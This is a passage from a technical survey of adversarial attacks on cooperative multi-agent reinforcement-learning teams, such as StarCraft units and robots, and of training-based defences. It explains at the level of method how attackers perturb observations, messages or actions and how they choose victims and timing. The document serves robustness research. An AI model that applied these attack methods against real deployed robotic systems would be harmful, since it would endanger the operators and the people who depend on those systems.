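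| Task | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The negative scores come from robots that ran backwards. Earlier attacks had mostly made them stop or fall, whereas the learned attacker could steer them. Zhang and colleagues' wider method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the attacker and the agent in turn as a defence.

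They also showed that the vulnerability doesn't come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, they computed the agent's optimal policy exactly, using a table instead of a network. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one cell still repeatedly drove it into a trap. The policy was optimal for an agent that knows its true position, and smoothing it would not remove the vulnerability.

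Learning perturbations directly becomes harder as observations grow. Qiaoben and colleagues criticise this approach as inefficient for Atari games, where the input has more than 6,000 numbers. The problem also grows with the number of agents attacked. An attacker who alters the observations of all eight marines in 8m has to produce 640 numbers at every step. By contrast, an attacker who chooses a target action for one marine has at most 14 options, and can then use gradients to find a perturbation that leads the marine to take that action. Qiaoben and colleagues use such a two-stage attack on single agents, and most later attacks on teams work the same way.

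### Choosing the victim and the moment

Lin and colleagues fixed the victim in advance. An attacker who can reach several agents may do better by switching between them, since the agent that matters most at the start of a battle may be irrelevant later.

AdapAM, the method in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, trains an attacker network to choose a victim and then a harmful action for it. Choosing in this order keeps the number of options manageable. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward. AdapAM does not have the real policies' weights, so it trains proxy agents to imitate the team's recorded behaviour. It then uses an attack by Carlini and Wagner to look for the smallest change to the victim's observation that makes the proxy choose the target action, and gives the altered observation to the real agent.

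Chen, Wang and colleagues tested their AdapAM attack in eight environments: four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. When it attacked one agent at every step, the win rate of a QMIX team in the StarCraft battle 8m fell from 100% to 0%. Their version of Lin and colleagues' attack, which had a fixed victim, reduced the win rate to 32%. AdapAM also reduced the win rate to zero in one other battle and in both football scenarios. Altering one unit at a time was less effective in the two largest battles, where the teams still won 22% and 28% of their games.

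AdapAM changed observations less than the other observation attacks did. Its largest change to any single entry averaged between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for the fixed-victim attack. AdapAM was also harder for a published anomaly detector to detect than any rival attack, but the detector still achieved F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

An attacker with several victims has to coordinate their actions. Two drones may be safe if only one swerves slightly but crash if both do. The MinMax attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore chooses the victims' target actions jointly. It looks for the actions that do the most harm, assuming that the other agents respond in whatever way best limits the damage. The attack then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find false observations that push the victims towards those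 actions.

In a simulated task in which six agents control robotic hands, MinMax altered the observations of three agents by up to 0.06 per entry. This raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward stayed slightly above its normal level. MinMax's advantage over simpler attacks is uncertain, because the Max-Cost attack, which does not account for the teammates' response, raised the safety cost to 18.6, and both figures varied by more than 9 in either direction.

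Standen and colleagues found that timing can matter as much as the choice of victim when an attacker alters messages between agents. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, the attacker changes some of the messages that a single agent receives. It chooses them by computing the gradient of a loss with respect to every incoming message and ranking the messages by the total size of their gradients. The victim is the agent whose top-ranked messages have the highest total, and the attacker acts only when that total exceeds a threshold. It then uses PGD to compute the changes. The loss either raises the probability of the action the victim rates worst or favours each action in proportion to how badly the victim rates it.

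Standen and colleagues' clearest evidence on timing comes from two of the simpler attacks they used for comparison. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars and four junctions, each car can only stop or go, so a changed action is always the opposite action. Both attacks altered randomly chosen messages in about half of all steps and differed only in how they picked the victim and the moment. One used the ratio of the car's highest and lowest action scores. It changed the victim's action every time, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.16 per episode. The other used the rule of the strategically timed attack, which attacks only when the scores are far apart. It changed the action in 96% of attempts and caused 15.2 collisions per episode. Their own attack, with the loss that aims for the worst action, caused 18.0.

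According to the summary by Standen and colleagues, their attack did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, where it outperformed the alternatives by an average of 42%. But in the traffic simulation, with about three quarters of all steps attacked, the simple rule based on score differences caused more collisions than their attack (22.0 against 14.1).

These results are for teams that share their full observations. Teams using RIAL, the method in which agents pick messages from a fixed set, were barely affected, with no attack causing more than 0.67 collisions per episode in the same simulation. Part of the reason may be that the attacker's budget was too small to turn one valid message into another. Each RIAL message was a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so two different messages were at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by only 1.

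### Attacks that never see the policy

All of these methods need the policy, a copy of it or many trial runs against it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much damage an attacker can do with less. Their attack exploits the agents' reliance on cooperation. StarCraft units win by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy, which they can't do if each believes a different enemy is the weakest.

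The Misalign attack first records the observations of all agents and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. This is possible because the agents all observe the same world. During the attack, PGD searches for small changes to the observations that make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents' observations become inconsistent with one another. The attacker does not need to know the agents' actions or rewards.

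The Hadamard attack adds a pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observations, whatever their values. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, which means that multiplying any two entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. For observations with four entries, the signs for three agents could be (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −) and (+, +, −, −). If two agents are chasing the same target, the attack in effect shifts the target in unrelated directions for the two agents.

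Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse and six StarCraft battles. They mainly compared them with an attack that imitates the policy from 5,000 steps of observations and actions. In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat this imitation attack. Misalign also beat it at many budgets in five of the six battles, and in two it came close to an attack with full access to the policy. The Hadamard attack did worse in the battles, and in three of them it was hardly better than random noise.

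Misalign normally used 5,000 steps of recorded observations, but 1,000 could be enough, and more didn't consistently help. At 64 steps per episode, as in Ahmed's experiments, 1,000 steps would take about 16 episodes. Misalign remained strong when it altered at least half of the agents. It picks the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from those of the other agents, on the theory that they hold the information the team agrees on. Using the same rule to choose victims for the Hadamard attack lowered the return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in food gathering, and by about six in the other two groups.

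The attack can slow the team down even when the team still finishes its task. In one food-gathering task where all agents must act together, Misalign with a budget of 0.2 made episodes about 139% longer. A study that counts only completed tasks would not detect this delay.

### Which assumptions about access are realistic?

The table lists what access each attack needs, both in preparation and while it runs.

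| Attack | In preparation | At each attacked step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD, as Ahmed used them | The policy's weights | Reads and alters every agent's observation |
| Lin and colleagues | The victim's weights and many games with the team | Reads and alters one agent's observation |
| Learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues | Many episodes with the agent, including rewards | Reads the true state and alters the observation |
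| AdapAM | Recorded observations and actions, and many episodes with states, rewards and control of the victim's actions | Reads the true state and alters any one agent's observation |
| MinMax | The weights of the policies and of a value network from training | Reads the true state and alters the victims' observations |
| Standen and colleagues' message attack | The policies' weights | Reads the agents' observations and alters messages to one agent |
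| Misalign | At least 1,000 steps of all agents' observations | Reads all observations and alters some or all of them |
| Hadamard | The number of agents and the size and range of their observations | Alters observations without reading them |

An attacker could plausibly get access to the weights of a team's policies. Robots of the same type often run the same neural network, so an attacker who captures one robot may have the policy of all of them. The attacker could also plausibly read observations if the robots send their sensor data over a communications network.

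Learning by trial and error is harder. The attacker would have to make the team fail over and over, and an operator would notice long before training finished, so in practice the attacker needs a good simulator of the task. Anyone can download one for a public benchmark, but a simulator of a private warehouse is harder to get.

AdapAM's claim to work in a "strict black-box setting" is therefore hard to accept. The attack doesn't need the policy's weights, but the attacker is allowed to take full control of the victim's actions while preparing it. The attacker also chooses the victim using the true state, which gives it more information than the agents, who don't have the true state after training.

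Every attack in the table also assumes that the attacker can write exact numbers into an agent's input. Andam and colleagues say they do not address how an attacker would gain this ability. They compare the Hadamard attack to feeding a vehicle false GPS or laser signals, but those signals would change only a few related readings. In their largest battle, the Hadamard attack shifts 256 of the 285 entries in each unit's observation by exactly ±ε. It is hard to think of a physical signal that would do this. Cruder interference, such as blanking out part of the observation, may be closer to the effect of a blocked sensor or lost connection.

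Speed is another obstacle. MinMax needed about 0.6 seconds to compute each attacked step, which is too slow against a robot that acts several times a second. FGSM needs only one gradient, so it would be fast enough in many more cases.

A defender testing a team of agents faces none of these obstacles, because they own the policy, the simulator and the training records. White-box attacks are therefore a sensible way to look for weaknesses, even where a real attacker could not carry them out.

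## How does an attack on actions work, and why can one victim bring down a team?

An observation attack can only produce actions that the policy would choose for some permitted false observation. The earlier robot waits when d = o₁ − 2o₂ + 0.5o₃ is positive. With a budget of 0.1 per entry, the attacker can lower d by at most 0.35, so if d is 0.5, the robot waits whatever the attacker shows it. An attacker who intercepts commands to the motors can replace "wait" with "go" without knowing d.

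*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper on single-agent attacks, treats attacks on observations and attacks on actions as changes to the victim's policy. An attacker that can alter actions without limit can turn the policy into any other, while one that alters observations can reach only some policies. Lin and colleagues encountered this limit in StarCraft, where small changes to a unit's observation often failed to make it take the actions their learned attacker had chosen.

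An action attacker must still obey the rules of the environment (it can't make a dead marine shoot, for example) and usually has a limited attack budget. Within these limits, it chooses which action to force, when to force it, and on which agent.

### From a random action to the worst one

The simplest attack forces a random legal action, which may do little harm. Suppose a marine's network gives a score of 5.1 to shooting the weakest enemy, 4.9 to shooting the enemy beside it, 3.0 to stopping and 1.2 to walking forward into enemy fire. A random attack may well pick the second option, which costs the team almost nothing. The value-minimising attack always picks the last:

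ãᵢ = argminₐ Qᵢ(τᵢ, a)

Here argminₐ means "the action a with the lowest value", and Qᵢ is the network the victim uses to choose its best action. The attacker needs that network and the victim's history, but does not need to be trained.

A variant uses Q_tot, QMIX's estimate of the whole team's future reward, and keeps the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed:

ãᵢ = argminₐ Q_tot(s, a, a₋ᵢ)

For a QMIX team, the two formulas give the same action, because monotonic mixing means the action with the lowest Qᵢ also gives the lowest Q_tot. The second formula can matter for methods that combine the scores differently.

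Both formulas consider only the current action and assume that the victim will act well afterwards, which is wrong if the attacker intends to attack again. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can plan for repeated attacks. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) shows that a most harmful attacker always exists against a team with fixed policies.

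### Choosing the moment

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues compared four ways to attack a team through one compromised agent. The first forces random actions at random times. The second, a version of the strategically timed attack, interferes only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. The third, called "counterfactual", trains an attacker to change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible, and the fourth, called "zero-sum", trains one to lower the team's reward.

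On the StarCraft map 3m, where three marines fight three others, the QMIX team won 95.5% of its games without an attack. When one marine was attacked in a quarter of all time steps, the team won 32% of its games under the random attack, 18% under the timed attack, 19% under the counterfactual attack and 21% under the zero-sum attack. When half of the steps were attacked, it won at most 6.5% under any of the attacks.

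The ranking of the four attacks is less certain than the damage they do. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with attackers who had to imitate the policies from recorded behaviour. The team then won 13.5% of its games under the timed attack, so that attack was slightly more effective with less information. Under the random attack, which should hardly depend on such information, the team won 47.5% instead of 32%. Differences of a few percentage points between attacks therefore mean little.

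Timing the attacks also didn't help everywhere. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without communicating, and the team covered 1.61 on average. Random and timed attacks on a quarter of the steps both reduced this to 1.31. The counterfactual attacker, which aims at the teammates, reduced it to 1.01.

### Evolving a set of attackers

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces attackers that learn whom to attack as well as when. They were designed to help train a more robust team, but they also became a standard test for undefended teams. The budget K is the total number of actions an attacker can alter in a game. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and the number of attacks it has left, then picks one agent or nobody, so with eight marines it has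 nine options. The value-minimising rule then determines the victim's action.

Such an attacker tends to use up its budget at the start of the game. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues penalise the attacker for departing from a reference rule that attacks only rarely. They also train several attackers together and reward them for making different choices in the same states, because a single attacker may find only one weakness.

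The evolutionary part is an archive of past attackers. In each generation, the method draws attackers from the archive, favouring the more harmful ones, and trains them further. A new attacker enters the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, the method keeps one of the two at random. Once the archive is full, the newest attacker replaces the oldest.

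These attackers, known as EGA, were far more harmful than random interference. Across six StarCraft maps, the undefended QMIX team won about 95% of its games without an attack, 75% under a random attack and 32% under EGA, with budgets of only four to eight altered actions per game. The win rate depends heavily on the budget. On 2s3z, a battle between teams of five, the team won 59% of its games with six altered actions, 27% with eight and 3% with fourteen.

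### Attacking the agents that come to help

EGA attacks one agent at a time, which leaves that agent's teammates free to protect it. The Wolfpack attack, described in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also targets the teammates. Each Wolfpack attack lasts four time steps.

In the first step, the attacker picks a victim at random and forces its value-minimising action, using the formula with Q_tot. The attacker then has to predict who will help. It measures how far the forced action lowered Q_tot and computes a single imaginary training update, in which the teammates' scores change to make up for the loss. For each teammate j, it converts the scores before and after this update, Qⱼ and Q̃ⱼ, into probabilities and computes

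D_KL(softmax(Qⱼ) ‖ softmax(Q̃ⱼ))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The attacker picks the teammates with the largest divergence as the follow-up victims and forces their value-minimising actions for the next three steps. The update never takes place in the agents' real networks, so the attacker guesses which teammates would respond without waiting to see which do.

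To choose when to start, the attacker uses a transformer (a network for sequences) to predict future states and observations. For each possible start in the next 20 steps, it uses these predictions to estimate how much Q_tot would fall over the four steps of an attack. The larger the estimated fall from starting now compared with starting later, the more likely the attacker is to start now.

A game on the map MMM shows why it matters which teammates the follow-up attack targets. The team consists of seven marines, two tougher marauders and a medivac, which heals the others. The first attack pushed one unit forward into enemy fire. When the follow-up attack hit the four units closest to the victim, the medivac kept healing it, another unit shielded it, and the victim survived. The victim died when Wolfpack's own rule chose the targets, which were the medivac, the shielding unit and two units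 that were shooting at the victim's attackers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested the attack on the same six maps that Yuan and colleagues used. An undefended QMIX team won 98.7% of its games without an attack, 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under EGA and 39.4% under Wolfpack. Teams trained with two related methods, VDN and QPLEX, fell to 44.1% and 33.1% under Wolfpack. The table breaks down the QMIX results. Its last two columns give the largest number of actions each attack could alter in a game, calculated from the attack settings.

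| Map | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Altered actions, EGA | Altered actions, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 54.0% | 39.8% | 8 | 14 |
| 3m | 99.2% | 66.5% | 31.0% | 4 | 4 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 72.4% | 84.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 8m | 97.6% | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4 | 10 |
| MMM | 99.2% | 70.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 26 |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 8 | 26 |

The comparison with EGA is less fair than it looks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave all attacks the same K, but K counts attacked time steps, and Wolfpack can attack up to four agents in one step. On 8m and MMM, where its lead is largest, Wolfpack could alter two to three times as many actions as EGA. These extra actions could explain much of its lead, since the win rate fell steeply as the budget grew in Yuan and colleagues' tests on 2s3z. On the two maps where both attacks could alter the same number of actions, Wolfpack did much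 better than EGA on 3m and worse on 3s_vs_3z.

EGA was also much weaker here than in the original tests, where undefended teams won 32% of their games against it, fewer than against Wolfpack. Each group trained its own teams and attackers, so neither result settles which attack is stronger.

The best evidence for Wolfpack's central idea is a comparison that held the number of follow-up victims constant. On 8m and MMM, the attack did less damage when it targeted the agents nearest the first victim instead of the predicted helpers. It also did less damage when it started at random times.

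### How the damage spreads

An attack on one agent can hurt the team even if the other agents make no mistakes. In 3m, a marine that runs away leaves two against three, which may be enough to lose the battle. Under most of their attacks, Liu and colleagues saw the compromised marine stay away until its teammates were dead and then walk into enemy fire. A StarCraft win rate doesn't separate the effect of losing one fighter from the effect of mistakes by the others.

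In cooperative navigation, if the three agents contributed equally to the 1.61 landmarks covered without an attack, a team with one useless member should still cover about 1.07. With one agent attacked at every step, the team covered only 0.49 to 0.57. By this rough estimate, about half of the loss came from the two unattacked agents, or from the compromised agent getting in their way.

One reason is that agents learn conventions that work only when their teammates behave normally. During ordinary training, a teammate rarely abandons its role for long, so the others get little practice at replacing it. Yuan and colleagues show this on MMM. When an attack drew a marauder away at the start of the battle, the rest of the team attacked as usual instead of waiting for it, and suffered heavy losses. Later, an attack stopped the medivac from healing marines that were close to death, and healthy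 units wandered about when they could have moved in front of the marines.

Another reason is that the victim's behaviour changes what its teammates observe. Their observations are still accurate, but they show situations that were rare in training, so the outputs of the policy networks become unreliable. In one game of cooperative navigation, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another. The teammate stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Lost information can have a similar effect. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of three agents in a row, where the middle one relays messages. If it fails, the outer two lose contact with each other, although both still work.

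An attacker can exploit this influence. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) control one agent and try to mislead the rest. Their method, AMI, trains a network to predict how the teammates will respond to the controlled agent's actions. A second learner, which is given the true state during training, picks a harmful target action for each teammate. The controlled agent earns extra reward when the predicted responses move towards these targets. The attack doesn't need the teammates' weights, and after training the controlled agent acts only on its own observations.

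AMI did more damage than the rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, it split the team into two groups that arrived at different times, so the first group faced the whole enemy force alone. The marines also spread their shots over many enemies instead of concentrating on one. AMI caused these coordination failures among marines whose own observations and actions it had not altered.

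Li and colleagues also tested AMI on real robots. Ten small wheeled robots had to gather in one place, and the attacker controlled one of them. The team and the attacker both learned in simulation and then ran with fixed policies in an indoor arena, with ten trials per attack. AMI kept the robots further apart than any rival attack, and the difference was statistically significant. In the example they show, AMI drew one of the other nine robots away from the group, while under the rival attacks all nine gathered as usual. This confirms that the influence carries over to physical robots, but one stray robot is a much smaller failure than the lost battles in StarCraft.

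Once a teammate goes wrong, it can mislead others in turn. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing how such failures spread. It first flags any agent whose policy has become unusually sensitive to small changes in its observation. Because this may flag a sensitive teammate before the attacked agent, the method then uses value networks to estimate whose actions affected whom, and follows the strongest influence back to its source. In cooperative navigation and StarCraft, it identified the attacked agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. It assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, so a Wolfpack attack would be harder to trace.

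Shared networks can add to the damage. An action attack bypasses the victim's network, so the forced error doesn't repeat in the other agents. But if two teammates share a network and see the same strange behaviour from the victim, they will tend to make the same mistake in response. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from observation attacks. Li and colleagues mention an earlier attack that computes a perturbation for one victim and transfers it to the others. The near-total failure of Ahmed's robots, which shared a network, is also consistent with this explanation.

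Teammates can also limit the damage. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, the healthy agents have a response that cancels a small increase in the safety cost caused by the others, though a trained policy may not find it. The paper also derives an upper limit on the harm from an observation attack. This limit grows with the square of the number of victims but only in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Actual harm may stay well below the limit, but the result fits Wolfpack's strategy of attacking the agents that would otherwise compensate.

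### Why action attacks have received less attention

Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not fully explored malicious action attacks on cooperative teams. One likely reason is that researchers could adapt FGSM, PGD and similar tools from work on images to attack observations. Image classifiers only output labels, so that work had no equivalent of tampering with a motor command.

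An action attack is informative only if the attacker has a budget. An attacker who controls every action controls the team completely, so we learn nothing about the policies when the team fails. For discrete actions, researchers set limits such as the number of altered actions or the number of attacked steps. These are easy to confuse, as the comparison between EGA and Wolfpack shows.

Attacks on actions also require extensive access. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* justifies its use of observation attacks by arguing that interfering with sensors is more realistic than AMI, which needs direct control of an agent, or Wolfpack, which needs access to the helpers too. Wolfpack also uses the true state and QMIX's mixing network, neither of which the agents need after training.

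Actions can also go wrong without an attacker, for instance when a motor fails. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) notes that most successful MARL methods assume that agents reliably carry out their actions. Its method, MARTA, divides the work much as EGA does. One learner decides when a malfunction occurs and which agent it affects, and another controls that agent. *SAJA* (2025) attacks both observations and actions. At each step it picks several victims at random, falsifies their observations, and then alters the actions their policies choose in response.

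## How does training on perturbed data work as a defence?

The simplest way to prepare a team for attacks is to include them in its training, which is called dataset augmentation. A developer takes an ordinary algorithm such as QMIX or MAPPO and inserts false observations or forced actions into the games the team learns from, without changing the algorithm's networks or update rule. The idea comes from image recognition, where developers enlarge a training set with cropped, rotated or noisy copies of its pictures and keep the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the developer has to decide what to record after each perturbation, and that decision affects what the team learns.

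### Perturbing what the agents observe

Lee and colleagues trained several QMIX teams on perturbed StarCraft battles, mainly as rivals for their own defence. They started from a model with one million steps of ordinary training and trained each team for ten million steps. With perturbed observations, a training step goes like this:

1. The attack picks one agent at random and alters its observation. In the noise version, it adds a random number to each entry, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the FGSM version, it takes a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.1.
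2. The victim acts on the false observation and its teammates act on true ones.
3. The algorithm stores the step, including the false observation and the resulting reward, and later draws batches of 32 stored games to update the networks.

This record needs no correction because it already includes the consequences of the false observation. If a marine is misled into enemy fire, the record includes the resulting loss of reward, and the following steps start from the position the mistake left the team in. The team therefore practises both interpreting unreliable observations and recovering from errors. The attack picks one victim per step, so each of the eight marines on the map 8m receives a false observation in about one step in eight.

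A developer can also let the agents play normally and alter the stored observations afterwards. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Zhang and Guo, 2021) did this with single agents in video games. The method uses gradient descent to change a stored observation s into a nearby ŝ that minimises the policy's training objective. It keeps the action and the reward, so (s, a, r) becomes (ŝ, a, r), and recalculates only the estimate of how much better the action was than expected. The altered steps then replace a chosen fraction of the originals.

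Training on perturbed data resembles image augmentation because the stored action serves as the label. The policy learns to respond to the perturbed observation ŝ as it did to the clean observation s, which makes sense as long as the true situation is the same. But the agent chose its actions using clean observations, so the data don't include the consequences of mistakes it would make under attack.

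### Perturbing what the agents do

To perturb actions, Lee and colleagues' simplest rule picks one agent at random in 30% of steps and forces it to take a random legal action. A harsher rule would force the action with the lowest value. Under both rules, the environment has to carry out the forced action during the game, because the next state and the reward depend on it.

The developer can now record either the action the agent chose or the one the environment carried out. A small example shows why the choice matters. Two robots stand at a heavy crate, and each either lifts or leaves. If both lift, the team earns 10. If both leave, it earns 2. If robot 2 lifts alone, the crate falls and the team loses 20, but if robot 1 lifts alone, the team earns 0. An attacker switches robot 1's action with probability p.

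Suppose both robots choose to lift, and the attacker makes robot 1 leave. If the record contains the chosen actions, it reads "both lifted, reward −20". Over many games, the average reward recorded for lifting together is

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

and for leaving together it is 2(1 − p) + 0p = 2 − 2p. The estimates include the risk of interference, so the team can learn to avoid plans that fail badly when robot 1 does the wrong thing.

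If the record contains the executed actions, the entry is "robot 1 left, robot 2 lifted, reward −20", which is also true. However often the attacker interferes, the average reward stays at 10 for lifting together and 2 for leaving together. An ordinary value-learning algorithm would therefore learn the reward for each pair of executed actions but nothing about the attacker. In longer tasks, it would still gain some experience of unusual positions.

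Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, store the action the policy chose, together with the reward and next state that the altered action produced. Tessler and colleagues store the executed action but change the update rule to compensate. When they estimate the value of the next state, they assume that the attacker will take control there with probability α. With PPO, the developer should record the chosen action, because the update adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy selected.

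### Why a fixed dataset is enough for observations but rarely for actions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot test actions for itself. A developer can still add noise to the recorded observations, because a false reading would not have changed the true state, and the recorded action remains a sensible response to that state.

Actions are harder. If the recorded robot turned left, the dataset doesn't show what would have happened had its motor turned right. Ayabe and colleagues point to a second obstacle. Many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions, since value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. The algorithm they use, TD3+BC, maximises

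Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action. The second term penalises every departure from it.

If a worn motor delivers 30% less torque than the policy commands, the policy has to command about 0.71 to get a torque of 0.5. If the recorded robot had a healthy motor and commanded 0.5, the penalty pulls the policy back to 0.5 and the leg receives 0.35. Ayabe and colleagues prove more generally that if good performance under the perturbation requires commands outside the permitted distance from the recorded behaviour, one can't expect the algorithm to learn them from the clean data alone. They grant that a dataset that happens to contain the compensating commands could be enough. Their solution is to train offline, then continue training in a simulator with perturbed actions.

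### Folding the attacker into the environment

Lee and colleagues' theorem, which lets a developer treat a fixed attacker as part of the environment, rests on a short construction. Suppose the action attacker replaces the chosen joint action â with ã with probability g(ã | s, â). The team then faces these transition probabilities:

P̃(s′ | s, â) = Σ g(ã | s, â) P(s′ | s, ã), summed over all ã

The next state still depends only on the present state and the team's choice, which is what a Dec-POMDP requires. The reward becomes an average in the same way, and the false observations simply become the observations that this new environment provides. Lee and colleagues use a slightly different construction, which adds the executed action to the state so that the reward can depend on it. (Their printed theorem has the chosen action in the transition formula, but the definition before it and the last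 line of the proof use the executed one, which must be what they mean.)

The proof compares two Bellman equations. A Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For a team under attack, it is

V(s) = E[R(s, ã, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the expectation covers the false observation, the team's choice, the attacker's replacement and the next state. Writing out the equation for the folded environment gives the same expression. Because the equation has only one solution, the two values are equal.

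The robots' folded environment is a new payoff table. When the attacker switches robot 1's action with probability p = 0.1, lifting together is worth 7 and leaving together 1.8, so training there correctly teaches the robots to lift. Against an attacker that switches it half the time, lifting is worth −5 and leaving 1, so they should leave. The better choice changes at p = 2/7, or about 0.29. The robots found the best policy for the environment they were given, but each attacker produces its own folded environment, and the theorem covers only one at a time.

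Which robot is attacked matters as much as how often. Robots trained with robot 1's action switched at p = 0.5 would have learned to leave. If the attacker then switches robot 2's action half the time instead, leaving is worth −9 and lifting is worth 5.

FGSM fits the theorem only loosely. Its formula is fixed, but the false observation it produces depends on the policy's current weights, so every training update also changes the folded environment. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) found signs of the resulting instability in Atari games. Halfway through training, PGD attacks on the same frame could push the policy towards very different actions depending on their random starting points. Wang suggests that this partly explains why agents learned more slowly under attack than in ordinary training.

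### Average return and worst-case return

Developers usually mix several conditions, for instance clean games with attacked ones. If D is the chosen distribution of attackers ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π against ν, dataset augmentation looks for

max over π of E[V(π, ν)], with ν drawn from D

A defence against the worst case looks for

max over π of min V(π, ν), with ν from a set B of permitted attackers

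As in the SA-MDP, the worst attacker changes with the policy. The average weights each attacker only by how often it appears in training.

The two objectives can lead to opposite behaviour even when the team has trained against every attacker considered. Suppose the robots play half their games without an attacker and half at p = 0.5, and can't tell which kind of game they are in. Lifting earns 10 in the first kind and −5 in the second, an average of 2.5. Leaving earns 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. Augmentation therefore teaches the robots to lift, although they lose 5 on average in the games with an attacker. A worst-case learner would leave, because its worst result is then 1 instead of −5, but it would earn only 2 instead of 10 in the games without an attacker.

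The right objective depends on the source of the disturbances. The average is the right target if the developer knows how often each disturbance occurs, as might be the case for sensor noise or worn motors. A deliberate attacker, however, has no reason to stick to the frequencies used in training.

The proportion of perturbed data also affects performance without perturbations. Ayabe and colleagues steadily raised the probability of perturbation during training. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score without perturbations fell from 95.1 after one million steps to 76.5 after three million. They attribute this to perturbed experience displacing normal experience in the stored data. They also tried an adaptive schedule, which raises the probability while the agent's score is improving and lowers it when the score falls. With this schedule, the score ended at 97.5 but dipped to 75.0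 during training, so the schedule's advantage in Hopper is less certain than the final score alone would indicate.

### "Augmentation" and "adversarial training"

Researchers use the terms "dataset augmentation" and "adversarial training" inconsistently. Kazari and Dán use "dataset augmentation" for adding one or more perturbations to training, and "adversarial training" for training the agents jointly with an attacker. In the survey by Standen and colleagues, "adversarial training" means retraining an agent against an attack, usually one on its observations, which largely matches Kazari and Dán's augmentation. The survey calls training against an opponent "competitive training" and classifies Tessler and colleagues' method as such, but its list of adversarial training methods includes a variant of ATLA, whose attacker is also a trained agent.

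Other labels are also confusing. Zhang and Guo used "adversarial data augmentation" to help agents cope with new levels of a game, not as a defence, and they explicitly distinguish their work from research on attacks. Wang compares "data augmentation" with "adversarial training", but both methods use perturbations computed from gradients, and neither uses a trained agent as the attacker.

A clearer test is whether the perturbations come from a rule chosen in advance or from an attacker that learns.

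| Method | Name in the paper | Source of the perturbations | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' simple rivals | Training under random or FGSM attacks | Random draws, or the gradient of the current network | Augmentation |
| Zhang and Guo | Adversarial data augmentation | Gradient changes to stored observations | Augmentation, but not as a defence |
| Ayabe and colleagues | Adversarial fine-tuning | A search against the starting policy, completed before fine-tuning | Augmentation |
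| Wang's own method | Adversarial training | PGD against the current policy | Borderline: a fixed rule with a worst-case aim |
| Tessler and colleagues | Action-robust learning | A second network trained to lower the reward | Learned attacker |

Wang's method is a borderline case because its stated objective is the worst-case return, but it approximates the worst attacker with a fixed procedure that considers only one step ahead. Results for such methods don't necessarily apply to augmentation with random noise, even when both have the same name.

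### What the training achieved for actions

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues ran an early test of training under action attacks. They used gradient descent to train both the agent and the attacker, which were neural networks, on simulated robots. For the PR-MDP, the version with complete takeovers, they set α to 0.1 and updated the agent ten times for each attacker update.

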